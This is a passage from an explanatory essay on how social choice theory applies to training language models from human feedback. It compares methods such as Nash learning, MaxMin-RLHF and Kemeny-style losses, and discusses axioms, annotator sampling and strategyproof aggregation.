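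Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard RLHF can do when the responses being compared come from the starting model, which is closer to common practice. Their analysis also treats one prompt at a time and leaves out errors in generalising to new prompts. Worst-case limits don't show how much value either method loses on typical questions, and a method with a high average can still serve a minority badly. The analysis assumes that everyone's values share one scale from 0 to 1, which is the comparison between people that Arrow rejected.

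The same limits apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' comparisons. The top chatbot could be less useful to the average user than one ranked below it. The ranking also depends on which pairs users compare, so Gölz and colleagues are concerned that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

### The worst-off group

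Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to protect minorities. It divides annotators into groups, fits a reward model to each, and trains the language model to maximize the average reward of the worst-off group. Suppose 70 per cent of people value response X at 10 and Y at 6, while the other 30 per cent value X at 0 and Y at 5. X has the higher average, 7 against 5.7, but MaxMin-RLHF chooses Y because the worst-off group gets 5 instead of 0.

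This requires comparing the groups' scores, and annotators' comparisons don't make that possible. A Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from all the larger group's scores fits that group's comparisons equally well. The larger group then gives X a score of 0 and Y a score of −4, which makes it the worse-off group under Y, and MaxMin-RLHF switches to X. The developers therefore have to decide what counts as zero for each group.

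Developers also have to find the groups. Halpern and colleagues write that they typically sort annotators by demographics or by patterns in their answers. Demographic groups may not match the real disagreements, and as with Polis, dividing people differently can change the result. If annotators are anonymous and each makes only one comparison, there are no patterns to find. An even split between two responses could then mean that everyone is indifferent, or that two halves of the population feel strongly in opposite directions. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart. Collecting a few more comparisons from each annotator may therefore help more than adding many new annotators.

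*Policy Aggregation* (2024), by Parand Alamdari, Soroush Ebadian and Procaccia, avoids the need for a shared scale. A policy describes how a system behaves in every situation. The paper scores a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. Adding 10 to all of someone's rewards, or multiplying them by 10, doesn't change these shares, so designers can use them with methods such as the Borda rule. However, designers must already know each person's reward function, and annotators' comparisons usually reveal far less than that.

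### Several reward models at once

In 2025 four of the researchers behind Halpern and colleagues' survey proposed a method that preserves disagreement without first sorting people into groups. It trains a small set of weighted reward models so that their combined choices match the split of opinion on each pair. A single set of scores can't do this for the five-voter profile, but two reward models can if one, with weight 0.6, ranks A over B over C and the other, with weight 0.4, ranks B over C over A.

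A chatbot could then show the response that each reward model scores highest, let users choose a model, or pick one at random for each answer. Random picking gives A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, so the minority gets a share in proportion to its size, as it would if a randomly drawn ballot decided each question. This method requires data on how opinion divides on each pair, not just on which option the majority chose.

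Reward models can match those divisions without identifying the real groups. Suppose half the annotators rank B over A over C and the other half rank C over A over B, so they split evenly on every pair. Two reward models, one ranking A over B over C and the other C over B over A, would match that split perfectly. A chatbot that picked between these two models would give A half the time, although nobody ranks A first, and would never give B, the first choice of half the annotators.

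### Losses that imitate Copeland and Kemeny

The losses that An and colleagues proposed in 2026 change the least. Developers would keep the usual comparisons and a single reward model, and replace only the formula that fits the scores. The value these losses favour is majority rule, and they need no information about groups. The Kemeny version charges each comparison:

1 / (1 + exp((*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)) / *τ*))

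When *τ* is small, this is close to 0 if the scores agree with the annotator and close to 1 if they don't. The total is therefore nearly the number of disagreements, which Kemeny's rule minimises.

An and colleagues tested their losses on artificial preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, with a separate score for each alternative and no language model. When they mixed groups with different preferences, the Kemeny version always chose the Condorcet winner if there was one, while the standard loss often did not. The Copeland version usually chose the right winner when the majorities were clear, but was unreliable near ties.

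The Kemeny loss may be difficult to use on a large model because it is nearly flat except where the two responses' scores are close. If *τ* is 0.1 and the wrong response scores 1 point higher, the gradient that would correct the scores is more than a thousand times smaller than under the standard loss. A larger *τ* increases this gradient but makes the loss a less accurate count of disagreements. The difficulty is a new form of an older one, that finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard.

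### Comparing the costs

The methods give quite different results in the two standard examples, if training is strong enough for the starting model not to matter:

| Method | Five-voter profile | Majority cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | B | A tie, which small errors break |
| Nash learning | A | Each a third of the time |
| Copeland or Kemeny loss | A | A tie |
| MaxMin-RLHF | A a third of the time, B two thirds | Each a third of the time |
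| Set of reward models, one picked at random | A 60 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent | Each a third of the time |

The figures for MaxMin-RLHF are based on grouping voters with the same ranking and assuming that every voter values a first choice at 2, a second choice at 1 and a last choice at 0.

Random answers are fair in that more than one view is represented, but they make a chatbot inconsistent. This matters little for questions about favourite colours, but more when people disagree about whether a chatbot should answer a dangerous question at all. If it answers a third of the time, someone who asks five times has an 87 per cent chance of getting an answer. In such cases, a single fixed response may be better, even if many people dislike it.

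Nash learning also takes more computation. Scoring eight responses with a reward model takes eight calculations, while comparing every pair takes 28. Swamy and colleagues' self-play avoids training two models against each other, which is often unstable, but it still needs the pairwise comparisons. MaxMin-RLHF and methods that use sets of reward models need several reward models instead of one, and MaxMin-RLHF also needs reliable groups.

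Developers who train on majority labels in effect already use the Copeland rule, but they do so to remove noise, not to change how disagreements are settled. Halpern and colleagues refer to "deployed" Nash learning but do not name a product that uses it. The papers on Nash learning, self-play, maximal lotteries and the new losses report experiments on summaries, simulated control tasks, colours and artificial preferences. None describes a public chatbot whose developer adopted the method to settle disagreements among people more fairly.

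## Where AI training breaks the assumptions of classical social choice

The methods in the last section change the voting rule, but classical theorems also make assumptions about the election itself. They assume that the rule can return any ranking of the alternatives, that every member of a known electorate submits a complete ballot, and that the vote determines the outcome. Dai and Fleisig listed several ways RLHF departs from these assumptions, and later work shows which departures cause problems and which are easy to fix.

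### Scores that share their weights

The proof that reward learning follows the Borda rule assumed that each response can get any score. A real reward model calculates all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. The simplest version is a linear reward model, which scores each response by a weighted sum of its features, and training can change only the weights.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proved that a reward model that scores responses by a weighted sum of their features can reverse a unanimous preference, even when each annotator's ranking exactly follows their own weighting of those features. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and, under mild conditions, every other convex loss (one whose slope never falls as the error grows).

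Suppose ten annotators compare four responses that differ in length and friendliness. Nine of them give length a weight of 1 and friendliness a weight of 3. The tenth only wants short answers.

| Response | Length | Friendliness | Nine annotators | Tenth annotator | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 1st | 4th | 2.84 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 2nd | 3rd | 1.85 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 4th | 2nd | 0 |
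| D | 8 | 11 | 3rd | 1st | −0.06 |

All ten prefer D to C, but minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over all six pairs gives weights of 0.049 for length and 0.043 for friendliness. With these weights, D loses 0.10 relative to C for being shorter and gains only 0.04 for being friendlier, so D scores lower than C.

The nine annotators' own weights would rank D above C but fit the other comparisons badly. A beats B by 9 to 1 and differs from it only in length, so the model needs a fairly high weight on length. If friendliness got three times that weight, the model would predict almost complete agreement that A is better than C, and the tenth annotator's label would add a lot to the loss. Disagreement therefore limits how large the weights can be. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* compares this limit to a budget whose allocation depends most on comparisons that are common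 or involve very different responses. C and D are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss.

The damage in this example is small for the same reason. Annotators also rarely agree unanimously. Halpern and colleagues accept this, but they study unanimity because it is the strongest signal of consensus annotators can give. The result matters more if the voters are a few principles instead of many people, as in constitutional AI. A response could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward.

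A model trained on majority labels can still violate unanimous preferences, although the Copeland rule respects them in ordinary elections. Sometimes no set of weights can produce the majority's ranking, so the model has to reverse at least one majority. A rule based only on which side won each pair treats narrow and unanimous majorities the same, so the reversed majority may be a unanimous one.

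*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* offers a rule that avoids both failures. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the highest Copeland score that some set of weights could put there. The weights must also be consistent with the places already filled and every unanimous preference. A linear programme can check each possibility, so the rule runs in polynomial time, and in the example it returns A, B, D, C. But it requires the majority preference on every pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, which developers would have to estimate from sparse data. The paper presents the rule as theory and doesn't claim that it outperforms existing training.

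### Richer models and better data

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* shows that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including those whose score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width. In the proof for polynomials, the number of responses grows with the degree, reaching 112 for degree 10. These theorems don't cover the much deeper networks that developers use, and they show only that some set of responses causes a failure.

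The same paper suggests changing the data instead. Under suitable assumptions, a linear model respects unanimity if the differences between the compared responses are all the same size and point equally often in every direction, so that no comparison has extra influence because of its size or direction. The model can still contradict majority preferences. Developers can choose or reweight comparisons to get closer to these conditions, but a language model's responses are unlikely to differ equally in every direction.

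*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) takes the data as given. Its method lets each response's score deviate from the weighted sum, and looks for the smallest total deviation that satisfies unanimity and as many majorities as cycles allow. A new response has no fitted deviation, so a second version also penalises the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong. On a real dataset about deliberation, the resulting linear model violated 16.12 per cent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than the Bradley–Terry one. So violations occur in practice, and most remained under this method. The figure doesn't show how many of the violated preferences were unanimous.

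*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* argues that more detailed descriptions of responses can help a reward model tell them apart but can also expose preferences that no set of scores can fit. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. If a coarse description makes X and Z look identical, the model has to predict an even split between them. A finer description distinguishes all three, but to match the annotators' preferences, X would have to score ln 2 above Y, Y ln 2 above Z, and Z ln 2 above X, which is impossible.

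The paper divides a reward model's avoidable loss into a part caused by information the description leaves out and a part caused by disagreement that no set of scores can fit. Adding detail to the description reduces the first part but tends to increase the second. On real preference data, their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

This is a weak reason to prefer coarse descriptions. A model can produce any scores from a finer description that it could from the coarse one, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, adding detail can't make the best fit worse. In the example, the finer description reveals a cycle that was already there, but under either description the best model gives all three responses equal scores and fits equally badly. The optimum at an intermediate level of detail probably reflects limited data or limited models.

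### One comparison per person

An annotator usually compares a tiny share of the possible pairs, and the developer often doesn't record which labels came from the same person. An even split between two responses can then mean either general indifference or strong disagreement, as the last section noted. A second, similar question to each person tells these populations apart, if indifferent people choose at random:

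| Each person's two answers | All indifferent | Two opposed halves |
|---|---|---|
| First option both times | 25% | 50% |
| Second option both times | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |

Halpern and colleagues compare a response that everyone values at 2 with one that half the people value at 3 and half at 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, the product of people's values, is higher for the first. The difference matters to anyone who cares about inequality.

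*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly what short ballots can reveal in a linear model. The paper assumes that every person's weight vector has the same magnitude, and that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. One comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest average value. If a person compares pairs that differ in random directions, the average of the directions they choose is proportional to their weights. Averaging one such choice from each of many people therefore gives the direction of the population's average weights.

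One comparison can't show how people's weights vary around that average. Suppose that in one town, half the people want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. In another, half want formal answers, half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. Any single question splits each town evenly, unless its people are indifferent between the two answers. But the towns differ if each person chooses first between a long formal answer and a short informal one, and then between a long informal answer and a short formal one. In the first town, everyone chooses the same length both times, while in the second, everyone switches length.

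Ge and colleagues prove that, given enough people, developers can recover the whole distribution of weights from two comparisons per person, or from one comparison that also records whether the preference is strong. The two-comparison method takes little extra work, since developers mainly need to ask each annotator twice and keep the answers together.

The assumption about length is more demanding because it requires everyone to have the same overall strength of preference, much as RoboVote gives every voter the same total utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) doesn't make this assumption. Without it, as explained earlier, anonymous comparisons aren't enough to determine the average value of a response. The paper studies direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward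 model but also ranks responses by Borda score.

In one example, three equally large groups judge summaries. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33, but training favours the medium one, which averages 1.

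This error depends on how much preferences vary, so Shirali and colleagues can partly correct it if each comparison comes with a second one by the same person. Correcting it completely is much harder. Even if every type of person labels every pair, the only direct training methods that reliably find the best average use just the pairs on which all types agree. To use the rest of the data, developers have to train separate reward models, which costs more.

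Asking people for the best of three responses also helps, because it can distinguish the two populations from earlier that split evenly on every pair. In the first, half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B, so nobody chooses A. In the second, half rank A over B over C and half rank C over B over A, so half choose A. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that such questions reveal essentially the whole distribution of preferences under certain conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that pairwise labels mix up groups with different preferences, and that developers may need ternary feedback.

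*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how a forced choice can make indifference look like disagreement. The time an annotator takes to answer may indicate how strong their preference is.

Researchers disagree about how much these losses matter for average welfare. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kazusato Oko and colleagues subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

### Hired voters

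Classical theory takes the electorate as given, but an AI company hires its annotators, so whom it hires can decide the result. Suppose 52 per cent of users prefer answer A and 48 per cent prefer answer B, while 48 per cent of annotators prefer A and 52 per cent prefer B. In the idealised training described earlier, with a strength *β* of 10 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the model would give A 69 per cent of the time if trained on the users' labels, but 31 per cent of the time if trained on the annotators' labels.

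Such differences between groups are common. Halpern and colleagues cite several studies showing that ideas of correct behaviour vary with background and culture, including PRISM, a 2024 dataset of individual feedback by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people with no leaning valued each of the four answers. "Not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice, had the highest average value across everyone. The next answer up the scale had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. A sample with fewer Republicans could also change the average.

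Developers can correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, as pollsters do. This works only for characteristics the developers record, and only if they hired some people from each group. Even when the weighting represents users accurately, they have no vote on who sets it or what happens to the result, whereas citizens can vote against a government.

### The price of honest labels

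Annotators who care about the result may also lie, and keeping track of each person's labels makes it easier to limit that person's influence. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes Median-of-MLEs, a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains the labels. The method is approximately strategyproof because, as with the library on a street, a median limits what anyone can gain by exaggerating.

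Taking the median also discounts strong preferences that are sincere. Suppose three annotators give a feature weights of −1, −1 and 8. A model that uses the average, 2, would favour responses with this feature. A model that uses the median, −1, would avoid them, even though each extra unit of the feature is worth 6 to the three annotators combined. If the third annotator's true weight were 800, the median would still be −1. The total value lost by using a median therefore has no general limit unless the designer limits how strongly people's preferences can differ.

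### What happens after the vote

Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model may meet every condition on how it ranks responses while the language model trained on it does not, because strong training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* therefore measures how a model's decisions affect each person.

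Suppose a system makes two kinds of decision equally often. In the first, option X is worth 12 more than option Y to Ann but 4 less to Ben. In the second, X is worth 2 more to both. The table shows each person's average gain compared with a system that tosses a coin every time:

| How the system decides | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| X in 75 per cent of the first kind, always X in the second | 2 | 0 | 2 |
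| X in half of the first kind, always X in the second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first policy has the highest total but harms Ben. The second has the highest total that doesn't harm either of them.

To find such policies in general, the paper describes options by numerical features. For each decision, it subtracts one half from the probability that the model chooses the first option, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two options' features. The average of these products over all decisions is the model's impact. Each person's gain is the sum of the numbers in the impact, each multiplied by that person's weight for the corresponding feature. The achievable impacts form a convex set with flat sides, so a designer can use linear optimisation to maximise total gain, subject to limits on harm. The designer can then work back from the chosen impact to the model's own weights. The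 paper illustrates this with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food deliveries, chatbot responses and trolley problems.

The last row of the table shows the result of random dictatorship, a strategyproof rule that chooses Ann or Ben at random and follows that person's wishes. A majority vote on each kind of decision, with ties settled by a coin toss, gives the same result here. It is also strategyproof, because each vote is between only two options. In this example, ensuring honesty reduces the total gain from 3 units to 1.

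The paper also shows that ordinary RLHF has the same average effects as a random dictatorship if annotators make no random errors and each annotator's share of the labels is the same for every kind of question. This result applies to a model that keeps the fitted probabilities. Further training that makes the model nearly always choose the higher-scoring option would remove the protection against lying.

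Researchers disagree about whether comparisons can support limits on harm. Shirali and colleagues prove that only a weighted sum of people's values, such as the average, always gives the same answer whichever values one assigns to fit the same comparisons. They conclude that this rules out both maximising Nash welfare and protecting the worst-off group, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Measuring harm against a coin toss avoids part of this problem, because Ben's harm then depends only on differences between options. Adding 10 to all his values doesn't change it, and multiplying them by 10 doesn't change whether he is harmed. But someone has to choose the coin toss as the baseline, and Ben would have different grounds for complaint if the baseline were a system that always chose Y.

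Preferences can also change after the vote, as some of OpenAI's grant winners and the Habermas Machine study found. Developers can repeat a survey to track these changes. But if a chatbot has influenced its users, a new survey may partly measure the chatbot's effect, and the developer would have to decide whether the old or new preferences should count. Yudkowsky wanted to count people's extrapolated wishes, which no set of comparisons records.
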